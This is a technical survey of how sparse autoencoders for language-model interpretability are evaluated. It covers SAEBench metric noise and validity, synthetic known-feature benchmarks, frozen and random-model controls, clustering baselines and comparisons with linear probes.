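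Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold, but less than the paper suggests. With $S$ runs, the threshold becomes $t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$. Chanin puts this at roughly $1.6s$ for three runs and $1.0s$ for five, but the formula gives about $2.3s$ and $1.5s$. Three runs per SAE would therefore lower the threshold for one-latent sparse probing from 0.035 to about 0.02.

The audit repeated the exercise on three more SAEs, including one for GPT-2 Small and one for Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from Meta. The pattern was similar, although the standard deviations typically varied by up to a factor of two, and SCR with 500 latents was far noisier on GPT-2 Small (a CV of 27%). The thresholds in the table are therefore best read as rules of thumb.

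The figures in the table also apply to comparisons between two particular SAEs, not between two designs. Retraining the same design from another seed produces an SAE with a somewhat different score. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results over five training seeds. In one configuration the standard deviation was 0.004 on one-latent sae-probes and 0.009 on RAVEL disentanglement, compared with 0.001 for each in the audit's repeat runs. The comparison is rough because the paper's SAEs differ from the audit's in other ways. But if 0.004 is typical, someone who trains each design once needs a gap of about 0.016 on sae-probes to tell two designs apart, four times the figure in the table.

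Some of the differences that SAEBench reports are much larger than reseed noise. Its main SCR results are for 20 removed latents, where the formula gives a threshold of about 0.03. The Gemma Scope SAE scores 0.26, so a 30% lead over it would be about 0.08. The lead of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR is therefore probably not due to the evaluation seed, and the more serious doubt is whether SCR measures the right thing.

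Autointerp looks steady in the table only because the procedure stayed the same. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of those descriptions, using four kinds of autointerp score and two language models. In every case, these choices together accounted for more of the variance than the SAE's design did. For one score on Pythia-160M, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%.

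Those percentages describe scores of individual latents, and averaging over many latents removes much of the noise. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the averages were fairly stable, but that the ten best latents on one draw often overlapped with the ten best on another no more than chance would predict. The average scores of two SAEs can therefore be compared if both went through the same pipeline. Scores from papers with different pipelines are hard to compare, and picking individual latents by their score is even less reliable.

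### Scores during training

Low noise helps little if the SAEs being compared score almost the same. To test how well the metrics separate SAEs, Chanin trained two groups of SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and scored them at intervals during training.

One group has four clearly different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active latents. Each was trained on 1.5 billion tokens and has 28 checkpoints. The other group has four variants of the Matryoshka design that differ only in the number of nested dictionary sizes drawn at each training step. Chanin trained each variant three times from different seeds, on 300 million tokens.

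Most metrics rose during training. But SCR and TPP with 500 latents removed fell, which would imply that an SAE gets worse the longer it trains. TPP rose for all four SAEs when ten or fewer latents were removed and fell for all four when 50 or more were removed. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even with ten latents removed. The steeper of these two declines was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the part of the run the audit analysed, which is roughly three times the minimum reliable difference.

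This test assumes that training improves an SAE, which is plausible but not certain. Reconstruction clearly improves, but an SAE could reconstruct better while mixing its concepts more. The decline alone can't rule that out, which is one reason to also test the metrics on synthetic data.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) later saw SCR and TPP respond oddly to the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million activation vectors and ran SAEBench on them. More data didn't consistently raise SCR and barely changed TPP, even though the dictionaries changed a great deal. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the latents after 5 million vectors closely matched a latent of the SAE trained on 500 million, and 29% did after 50 million.

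Ghosh and colleagues take the flat TPP scores as a sign that this kind of concept separation needs little data. Given the audit, it seems at least as likely that TPP doesn't detect the improvement. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because matching a reference SAE isn't the same as being correct.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

The four Matryoshka variants allow a more exact test, because each has three separately trained copies. For every metric, Chanin split the variation in scores into the part between variants, the part between copies of the same variant, and the part between checkpoints within one training run. The share that belongs to the variants is

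$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

The share is rarely zero even when a metric records pure noise, because averages of random numbers also differ slightly. In simulations with random scores, the share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials, so the audit uses 0.20 as the threshold for a reliable signal.

Seven of the 34 scores cleared the threshold. Four of these are basic measurements: squared reconstruction error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between the input and its reconstruction, and the fraction of latents that ever fire. The other three are sae-probes with one and with five latents, at 0.27 and 0.25, and RAVEL disentanglement, also at 0.25. For ordinary one-latent probing, differences between variants made up only 0.05 of the variation in scores, while differences between copies of the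 same variant made up 0.71. If a researcher trained each variant once and chose the one that scored best on that test, the choice would depend mostly on the random seed.

A different variant ranked best for each of the three seeds on SCR with ten latents, and the same was true of eight other scores. Chanin calculates that if the winners were random, all three would differ 38% of the time.

The rankings from different metrics also matched less closely when the SAEs were similar. The audit measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two metrics rank the SAEs in the same order, −1 when the orders are reversed, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 for the four dissimilar SAEs and 0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants. Among these variants, ordinary sparse probing with one latent and with ten tended to give opposite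 rankings, with a correlation of −0.4.

Near-zero agreement among the metrics means that researchers can't count on the suite to choose between two small variations of a design, though much of the field uses it for this. It doesn't show that the metrics are invalid. A suite that deliberately measures several properties should produce some disagreement, and when four SAEs are about equally good, any order among them is mostly noise.

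### Testing the metrics on known features

A metric could give steady scores and separate SAEs well while measuring something unrelated to their quality. Checking for this requires SAEs of known quality. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a way to make them, using software that generates artificial activation vectors from features the researcher knows.

The standard version has 16,384 features, each a random unit vector $d_i$ in 768 dimensions, adjusted slightly to reduce overlap. To produce an activation vector, the software first draws a random number for each feature from a bell curve, with mild correlations between features, and switches the feature on if its number exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how common the feature should be, with base probabilities ranging from 0.4 for the most frequent feature to 0.0005 for the rarest.

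Then the software applies a hierarchy. It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a feature can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of any parent can fire at a time. In the authors' illustration, "golden retriever" is a kind of "dog" and "dog" a kind of "animal", and one animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Each feature that remains on gets a strength $c_i$, typically between 4 and 5 before an adjustment for how strongly its parent fires, and the vector is the weighted sum

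$$x = b + \sum_i c_i\,d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant. About 34 features are active at a time. The SAE trains only on $x$, and the researcher can compare what it learned with the true directions and strengths.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they believe real SAEs are also smaller than the set of features in a language model. They score recovery in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with true features one to one and averages how closely their directions align:

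$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j\cdot d_i|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ the number of features and $w_j$ the direction of latent $j$, scaled to length one. An MCC of 1 means every pair is perfectly aligned. The other score, F1, measures how well each latent detects its closest feature. It combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present).

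For the audit, Chanin trained 35 such SAEs, using five designs at seven levels of L0. He also built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is firing. He could not include autointerp, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model. The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and true quality for features that the SAEs have room to learn.

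| Metric | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 100 latents removed | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing ranks SAEs reasonably well, at least when judged against MCC. Its main weakness is that scores cluster near the maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test can hardly distinguish good SAEs from better ones.

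At its standard setting, TPP is uncorrelated with MCC and has a strong negative correlation with F1. Its correlation with MCC was higher (+0.42) on features beyond the 4,096 that the SAEs have room for, where a sound metric should show no correlation.

The results for SCR are more mixed. With ten latents removed, SCR correlates with MCC about as strongly as sparse probing does. But Chanin also scored the perfect oracle, which here holds the first 4,096 true features and has an MCC and an F1 of 1 by construction. It scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 50 or more latents removed, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores.

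A plausible reason is that a good SAE keeps the unwanted concept in very few latents. The procedure always removes a fixed number of latents, so after those few it deletes others that hold different information, some of which the classifier may need. An SAE that spreads concepts over many latents would lose less with each latent removed. This could also explain why scores fall during training when the procedure removes many latents, although the audit doesn't test it.

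Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC swings from +0.90 to −0.10 when the synthetic model changes, for example when features fire more often. Each variant has only five trained SAEs, so this is fairly weak evidence. On another variant, sparse probing with 16 latents has a correlation of 0.00 with MCC across the five SAEs. Chanin attributes this to an irregular relationship between MCC and L0 and doesn't count it as a failure. The oracle result and the negative correlations across 35 SAEs are stronger evidence against SCR.

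### How far the audit reaches

The evidence against these metrics is strongest where the synthetic data and the real model agree. SCR fails on both when many latents are removed. TPP fails the synthetic test at ten latents and the training test at 50 or more, so no TPP setting does well. The evidence against SCR with ten or 20 latents is less clear, and results already published with those settings aren't necessarily meaningless.

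Most of the evidence about real SAEs comes from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and only the repeat runs include other language models. The four different SAEs have one training seed each. The Matryoshka variants have three, which is the minimum for splitting the variance according to Chanin. The audit leaves out unlearning. It also leaves out absorption, because absorption is meant to diagnose one specific fault rather than measure overall quality.

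It is harder to judge whether the synthetic features resemble real ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that every feature is a straight direction, which may not be true of all concepts in a language model. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how they overlap, so the settings are guesses, and they warn that real networks may behave in ways nobody has thought to include. They describe the benchmark as a lower bound, meaning that an SAE that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing is weaker evidence that an SAE or a metric will work on one.

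The evidence for SAEBench's best-known result, the lead of Matryoshka SAEs, is mixed. Two of the five metrics on which they led are SCR and TPP, and no one has audited a third, absorption. The other two are sparse probing, where their lead was narrow, and RAVEL. However, when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SAEs on known features, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both MCC and F1 despite their poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one after another, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs may therefore well deserve their place near the top, even though part of the original evidence for it was unsound.

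### Reactions since May 2026

Later work has taken the audit into account to varying degrees. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey from September 2026, concludes that the audit weakens comparisons that depend on SCR and TPP. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports averages and standard deviations over several training runs for sae-probes and RAVEL. This is close to what the audit recommends, though the audit may not be the reason for it.

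Other researchers still use SCR and TPP. Ghosh and colleagues used both metrics in October without citing the audit, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) reported both in November, with between two and 100 latents removed. Researchers who install *SAE Bench* may not learn of the problem, because the documentation for version 0.6.0 predates the audit and lists both metrics alongside the other evaluations. It does recommend testing new designs at several levels of sparsity, so that noise isn't mistaken for an improvement.

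Chanin thinks the suite can be repaired and points to sae-probes, which uses many datasets and more careful tuning, as a model. It is less noisy than ordinary sparse probing and separates SAEs better. The audit also suggests using more datasets for the other metrics, training their probes more steadily, and choosing latents reproducibly instead of sampling them at random. In autointerp, scoring the same 1,000 latents every time cut the standard deviation from 0.004 to 0.002.

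### A correct ranking and a better alternative

If these repairs succeed, a metric would have the five properties used in the audit: it would track true quality, rise during training, give steady scores, separate similar SAEs and not depend on arbitrary settings. None of these properties involves an outside method, so even a correct ranking of SAEs can leave out a better alternative.

In the synthetic data, for example, the true features are known, so SAEs can be ranked directly by F1, without a proxy. The best, a Matryoshka SAE, reached about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained linear probes on the same activation vectors, one for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, and their F1 averaged 0.974. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, since they learned from labels and had their decision thresholds tuned, while a latent counted as firing whenever it was above zero. Still,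 someone who had labels and wanted to detect one of these features would do better with a probe than with the SAE at the top of a correct ranking.

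## Comparisons with random dictionaries and untrained models

Researchers usually take a high benchmark score as a sign that an SAE has learned something about the language model. A null control, such as an SAE with frozen random directions, tests that inference. One way to express the result is the share of the score that depends on the learning:

$$\text{share} = \frac{S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{control}}}{S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{chance}}}$$

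$S_{\text{chance}}$ is the score for guessing or doing nothing. If guessing scores 0.50 on a yes-or-no test, a trained SAE scores 0.72 and the control scores 0.69, then the SAE beats guessing by 0.22. Only 0.03 of that, or about 14%, depends on what the control lacks.

If a control matches most of a trained SAE's score, the score is poor evidence of learning, but the SAE may still have learned a great deal. The two could reach the same accuracy with different latents, and the trained latents could be better in a way the test doesn't measure. The control may also score well because it keeps some of the learning.

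### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues began with the synthetic data described earlier. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each recovered less than 10%, although all four reconstructed the data equally well. A feature counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction is above 0.8.

They also ran an easier version in which every feature was equally common, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0. BatchTopK and JumpReLU still found only three of the 3,200 features, with an explained variance of 0.67. TopK found 99.9% of them.

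TopK's success shows that 3,200 directions can be recovered from vectors with only 100 dimensions. It also makes the result weaker evidence against SAEs in general. On this data, TopK recovers the directions almost perfectly and BatchTopK recovers almost none, although the two methods differ only in whether every vector gets exactly $k$ active latents or the vectors in a batch get $k$ on average.

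TopK also did best when the team used SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated and hierarchical. The similarity between each true feature and its closest latent averaged 0.83 for TopK with 100 active latents and 0.38 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka SAEs best on the same benchmark. It's hard to say which ranking to trust, because the two teams measured recovery differently and Korznikov and colleagues kept the training settings from their own experiment.

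### Three SAEs with frozen parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three controls:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Its encoder trains normally.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but training can turn each one as long as its cosine similarity with its starting position stays at 0.8 or higher. That allows a turn of up to 37 degrees.
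- The frozen encoder multiplies the activation vector by a random matrix that never changes, so chance largely determines which inputs activate which latent. The activation thresholds and the decoder still train.

They trained all of these on 500 million tokens, with the same starting values and data order as the ordinary SAEs. The table gives average scores over three seeds for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160. An asterisk marks a control that scored significantly below the trained SAE (one-sided t-test, p < 0.05). The paper doesn't mark significance for probing with five latents.

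| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570* | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554* |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785* | 0.659* | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475* | 0.638* | 0.731 | 0.641* |
| JumpReLU, trained | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.843 | 0.722 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.578* | 0.694 | 0.790 | 0.551* |
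| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.789* | 0.672 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.609* | 0.635* | 0.747 | 0.623* |

The autointerp test used 200 latents per SAE and checked each latent's description on 100 passages, half of which activated the latent. The trained BatchTopK SAE had an average score of 0.90, and the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

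### How close the controls come

No single control comes close to the trained SAE on every metric. The abstract's claim that the controls "match fully-trained SAEs" uses the best control for each metric, which scores 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (the RAVEL test). The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on RAVEL but 0.66 on probing. Picking the best of several noisy scores also favours the controls.

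The significance tests don't support the word "match" very well either. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per metric, covering five versions of the controls, two SAE designs and three layers (two in Gemma-2-2B and one in Llama-3-8B). The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on one-latent probing and 20 on RAVEL. The gap was therefore not significant in 19 of the 60 probing and RAVEL comparisons, which is nearly a third, though the paper says roughly a quarter.

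Ten of the 19 comparisons in which the trained SAE was not significantly better involve the soft-frozen decoder, the control that keeps the most learning. Against the other controls, the trained SAE was significantly better in 39 of 48 comparisons. Each average comes from only three seeds, so a gap that isn't significant is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

The RAVEL scores also understate the gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder. Half of the score measures whether an edit leaves the other attributes unchanged, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One control on Llama-3-8B had zero explained variance and chance-level probing accuracy but still scored 0.485. If 0.5 is the baseline, the trained BatchTopK SAE at layer 12 gains 0.22 and the frozen decoder gains 0.05. About three quarters of the trained SAE's gain therefore depends on learning its decoder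 directions.

At the other two layers, the trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53, and the controls score roughly 0.48 to 0.52. The scores are close mostly because hardly any of the edits work at those layers.

The controls are stronger evidence against one-latent probing. The frozen decoder scores 0.692, only 0.029 below the trained BatchTopK SAE. That gap is smaller than 0.035, which Chanin's audit gives as the smallest reliable difference on this test. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary alone can inflate the score, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a concept by chance.

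The frozen encoder scores 0.638, close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from single entries of the residual stream. Picking from 73,728 random combinations of entries is therefore no better than picking from the 2,304 entries themselves. The trained SAE scores 0.083 higher than the frozen encoder, so more than a third of its margin above guessing depends on training the encoder.

### What the frozen SAEs still learn

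Probing and autointerp scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The encoder trains freely in both the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen-decoder baselines. Their good scores show that a latent can respond to a coherent set of inputs even if its decoder direction is close to random. A high autointerp score therefore doesn't prove that the direction is meaningful. But these results don't show that such scores are possible without learning. The frozen encoder is a better control for that claim, and it scores clearly lower on both metrics.

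The frozen decoder's directions in the table are drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they favour the directions in which the data vary most. Drawing them uniformly instead lowers BatchTopK's explained variance from 0.570 to 0.430. Its one-latent probing score falls to 0.669, significantly below the trained SAE's, although the same change slightly improved the JumpReLU control.

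The soft-frozen decoder needs the most care. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it can't find meaningful directions, because a given feature is extremely unlikely to lie within reach of any random starting point. For $m = 73{,}728$ latents, $n = 2{,}304$ dimensions and a required similarity of $\tau = 0.8$, they bound the probability by

$$m\,e^{-n\tau^2/2} = 73{,}728 \times e^{-737} \approx 5\times 10^{-316}$$

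The calculation covers only perfect alignment. If a latent starts perpendicular to a feature and turns towards it as far as the rule allows, its similarity to the feature becomes $\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$, which is 0.6 for $\tau = 0.8$. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So the rule prevents a latent from matching a feature exactly, but the latent can still learn a direction strongly related to it.

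Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits on BatchTopK. The table also includes the completely frozen decoder, whose directions were drawn uniformly, as in the soft-frozen runs. It also lists the highest similarity a latent can reach with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction.

| Required similarity to start | Reachable similarity | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
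|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (trained SAE) | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Probing and RAVEL scores stay fairly stable when the limit on how far the directions can move is set between 0.80 and 0.95. When the directions can't move at all, explained variance drops sharply from 0.691 to 0.430, and the RAVEL score drops from 0.681 to 0.562. Letting the directions move slightly is apparently enough to get most of the editing performance. Probing scores don't show the same drop, probably because probing depends on the encoder.

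The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from watching a JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had hardly moved. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that this is "lazy training", in which an SAE lowers its loss through small adjustments to a random starting point instead of learning new directions. However, a direction that has turned by 37 degrees is arguably a new direction.

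### A narrower claim and a four-step protocol

In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the abstract for ICML 2026, they make the narrower claim that current metrics are not enough to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. They add in the full text of the revised paper that their findings are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

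The experiments with TopK show why the narrower claim fits the evidence much better. On real activations, the frozen versions of TopK scored about as close to the trained version as the frozen versions of the other designs did to theirs. This only shows that the metrics can't confirm whether TopK recovers a real model's features. TopK may still recover them, so the result doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that TopK's success on synthetic data is an artefact of the simplified setup.

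Korznikov and colleagues also consider the objection that SAEs might represent concepts through groups of latents, which tests of single latents would miss. They reply that researchers label and steer individual latents, and that even with five latents, trained SAEs beat the best control by only 3 to 8%. But in the layer 12 results for BatchTopK, the lead grows from 0.029 with one latent to 0.052 with five. So the objection may have some merit, and five latents are still a small group.

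They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three controls on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE, then score them on every metric used to argue that the SAE has learned meaningful features. They also recommend repeating this with several seeds where possible, and looking at the gap on each metric separately instead of giving a single pass or fail. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one data-centre GPU, so the controls would add roughly 36 hours per seed. Most teams working at this scale have enough compute for that, but it quadruples the training time.

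### SAEs on transformers that have learned nothing

Another kind of control trains the SAE normally, but on activations from an untrained transformer with random weights. If the score stays high, it can't be evidence that the SAE has found something the language model learned.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with autoencoders trained on three randomised versions of those models. The first version used the weights from before training. The second replaced the values in each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start. A noise control used the trained model but replaced a token's embedding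 with a new random vector each time the token appeared.

Llama-3.1-70B described 100 latents per SAE and predicted activations from the descriptions. The reported score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random activating example above a random non-activating one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the noise control was near 0.5. In small transformers such as Pythia-70M, the randomised models did worse. This may explain why Bricken and colleagues found that autointerp scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

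Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs invent structure. A random transformer still receives real text, and each token has the same embedding every time it occurs. They illustrate how structure could survive with a toy model. Suppose the input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is sparse, the columns of $D$ are directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

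$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

which is a sum with the same sparse $z$ and new directions, so an SAE could still recover it. In other toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in real transformers.

The latents they found in random transformers fit this explanation. One responded to the word "small" and another to "tasks". Such latents are easy to describe, so they get good scores, but they say little about what a language model computes. To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens:

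$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. The entropy of this distribution is 0 for a latent that fires only on the token "small" and higher for one that responds to many tokens. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, but in randomised models it tended to stay low.

High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract, since the noise control's latents had consistently high entropy and made no sense. Entropy is more informative when combined with autointerp scores. In randomised models, latents that fired on a wider variety of tokens generally had worse descriptions, but the trained model also had latents that fired on many different tokens and were still easy to describe. Average autointerp scores hide these latents, which are probably the ones researchers care about most.

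### SAEBench's own test on Pythia-1B

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test for SAEBench. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, both before the model had any training and after it was fully trained. They left out the unlearning and absorption tests, which need a model that can answer questions or spell.

Most of the metrics that use labels clearly separated the trained model from the untrained one, especially sparse probing and SCR. On the untrained model, the SAEs did about as well as single residual-stream entries or worse. Autointerp scores were only slightly higher for the trained model.

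The trained model has an advantage in probing that doesn't depend on SAEs. An ordinary probe on the residual stream reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one, so the concepts were harder for any method to detect in the untrained model's activations. Even so, most of a probe's accuracy on these tasks doesn't require a trained language model, presumably because the words in a text reveal much about its topic or language.

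Loss recovered doesn't work for this comparison because an untrained model predicts text badly whatever happens to its activations. Karvonen and colleagues instead measured how far the model's output probabilities moved, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{SAE}}}{D_{\text{zero}}}$$

$D_{\text{SAE}}$ is the change in the model's output when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation vector, and $D_{\text{zero}}$ is the change when zeros replace it. The SAEs for the trained model scored much higher even though they changed its output more in absolute terms.

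TPP gave the opposite result, with higher scores for the untrained model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the metric is bad, because TPP measures changes in probe accuracy within one model, and the untrained model's probes start from a lower accuracy. But a probe that starts lower has less accuracy to lose, so it isn't obvious why this would raise the score. Chanin's later audit found that TPP tracks SAE quality poorly, so a fault in the metric is at least as plausible an explanation.

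The two teams also scored descriptions differently. Heap and colleagues mainly used "fuzzing", where the judge sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right place. SAEBench used a form of "detection", where the passages are unmarked. Fuzzing draws the judge's attention to particular tokens, which might help with latents that respond to single words. Karvonen and colleagues think this may partly explain why they saw a difference.

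The scoring method probably doesn't explain much of the difference between the two studies' autointerp results. Heap and colleagues also tried detection, and the trained and randomised models still had similar curves, including for Pythia-1B. The studies also differ in other ways, such as the judge model and the width of the SAEs. Their autointerp results are not far apart, since SAEBench found only a slight advantage for the trained model. SAEBench mainly adds that probing and SCR do separate the trained and randomised models, so the failure that Heap and colleagues found doesn't extend to every metric.

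### Reconstruction by clustering

K-means clustering provides another check on reconstruction, with a comparator that does learn from the data but uses a much simpler kind of structure. The method sorts activation vectors into groups and replaces each vector with the centre of its group:

$$\hat{x} = c_j, \qquad j = \arg\min_i \|x - c_i\|^2$$

Clustering works like an SAE with an L0 of 1, with the cluster centres as its dictionary. If activation vectors are sums of many features, as the superposition hypothesis implies, one might expect a method that allows only one dictionary entry per vector to do badly.

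In two middle layers of Pythia-70M, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 centres explains 72 to 87% of the variance. Basic ReLU SAEs with the same number of latents do about as well, while better designs often exceed 90%. In GPT-2, k-means with 3,072 centres explains about 87%, and an SAE with 32 active latents explains about 95%.

An explained variance of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that activations are sums of sparse features. The result isn't strong evidence against SAEs either. The better SAEs do reconstruct more, and the gap is larger when measured by unexplained variance, which falls from 13% to 5% in GPT-2. The models tested are also small, and their activations may depend mostly on the current token, which would suit clustering. Larger models may combine more concepts in each vector, and k-means would then need a separate centre for every combination.

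### Better than noise, worse than a rival

Suppose a new SAE scored 0.80 on RAVEL at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. It would beat every control in the first table by at least 0.06. If that gap held across several seeds, it would be good evidence that the SAE's score depends on learned directions. The score would still be well below the 0.87 that Karvonen and colleagues report for MDAS, the supervised method.

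Nobody who wants to edit facts or detect topics would otherwise use an SAE with a random encoder. These controls are therefore not part of Kantamneni and colleagues' "quiver" of methods a practitioner already has, and beating them doesn't show that adding an SAE to those methods helps. Conversely, if a frozen-decoder SAE did some job better than probes, prompts and fine-tuning, it would be worth using for that job, however random its directions were.

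## Probing: sparse autoencoders against ordinary classifiers

Linear probes are the usual way to detect a concept in a language model's activations, so they are the baseline for judging SAEs on this task. Kantamneni and colleagues published the broadest comparison of the two methods at ICML in 2025. They expected SAEs to help in difficult conditions. If latents correspond to concepts, a classifier using a few latents should need less data and be more robust than one using thousands of raw activation values.

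### 113 datasets and five rivals

The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and deliberately included hard ones. Probes predict, for example, whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, or whether a place in New York is in Manhattan. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and the test sets average 1,945 examples.

The main experiments use layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of Gemma-2-2B, and SAEs from Gemma Scope. For each text, the researchers ran the last token's activation vector through the SAE. As in SAEBench's k-sparse probing, they selected $k$ latents by the difference in averages and fitted a logistic regression (the usual way to train a linear probe) to them.

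In a first round of tests, probes did better when they used more latents ($k$) and when the SAE had a higher L0, while the SAE's width hardly mattered. The study therefore used the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths (16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents), with $k$ set to 16 or 128. It based these choices on test scores, which gives the SAEs a slight advantage.

Five ordinary methods worked on the raw activation vector:

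- Logistic regression gives a weight to every entry of the vector.
- PCA regression first reduces the vector to at most 100 principal components.
- Nearest neighbours classifies a text by the labels of the training texts with the most similar vectors.
- XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.
- The small neural networks have one to three hidden layers of 16 to 64 units.

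Each method had ten candidate settings. The measure was again the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where random guessing scores 0.5. Logistic regression most often scored highest of the five methods.

### Choosing from a toolkit with and without SAEs

The "Quiver of Arrows" test imitates a practitioner who must pick a method before seeing the test data. For each dataset, the researchers picked the ordinary method with the highest validation AUC, then picked again with SAE probes added to the candidates, and compared the two winners on the test data. When there were more than 128 training examples, they held out a fifth for validation. With fewer, they mostly used cross-validation, rotating which examples they held out.

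The test measures usefulness better than a comparison of averages does, because people can choose a different method for each task. Suppose an ordinary probe scores 0.90 on each of ten tasks, while an SAE probe scores 0.85 on eight of them and 1.00 on the other two. The SAE probe's average is only 0.88, so it looks worse than the ordinary probe. But if validation data show which two tasks suit the SAE probe, adding it to the toolkit raises the average from 0.90 to 0.92.

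The test also guards against the opposite mistake. Suppose two methods are equally good, and chance moves each test score independently with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.02$. Someone who always reports the higher of the two test scores would see an average gain of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.011$$

from adding a method that contributes nothing. Choosing by separate validation data removes this gain.

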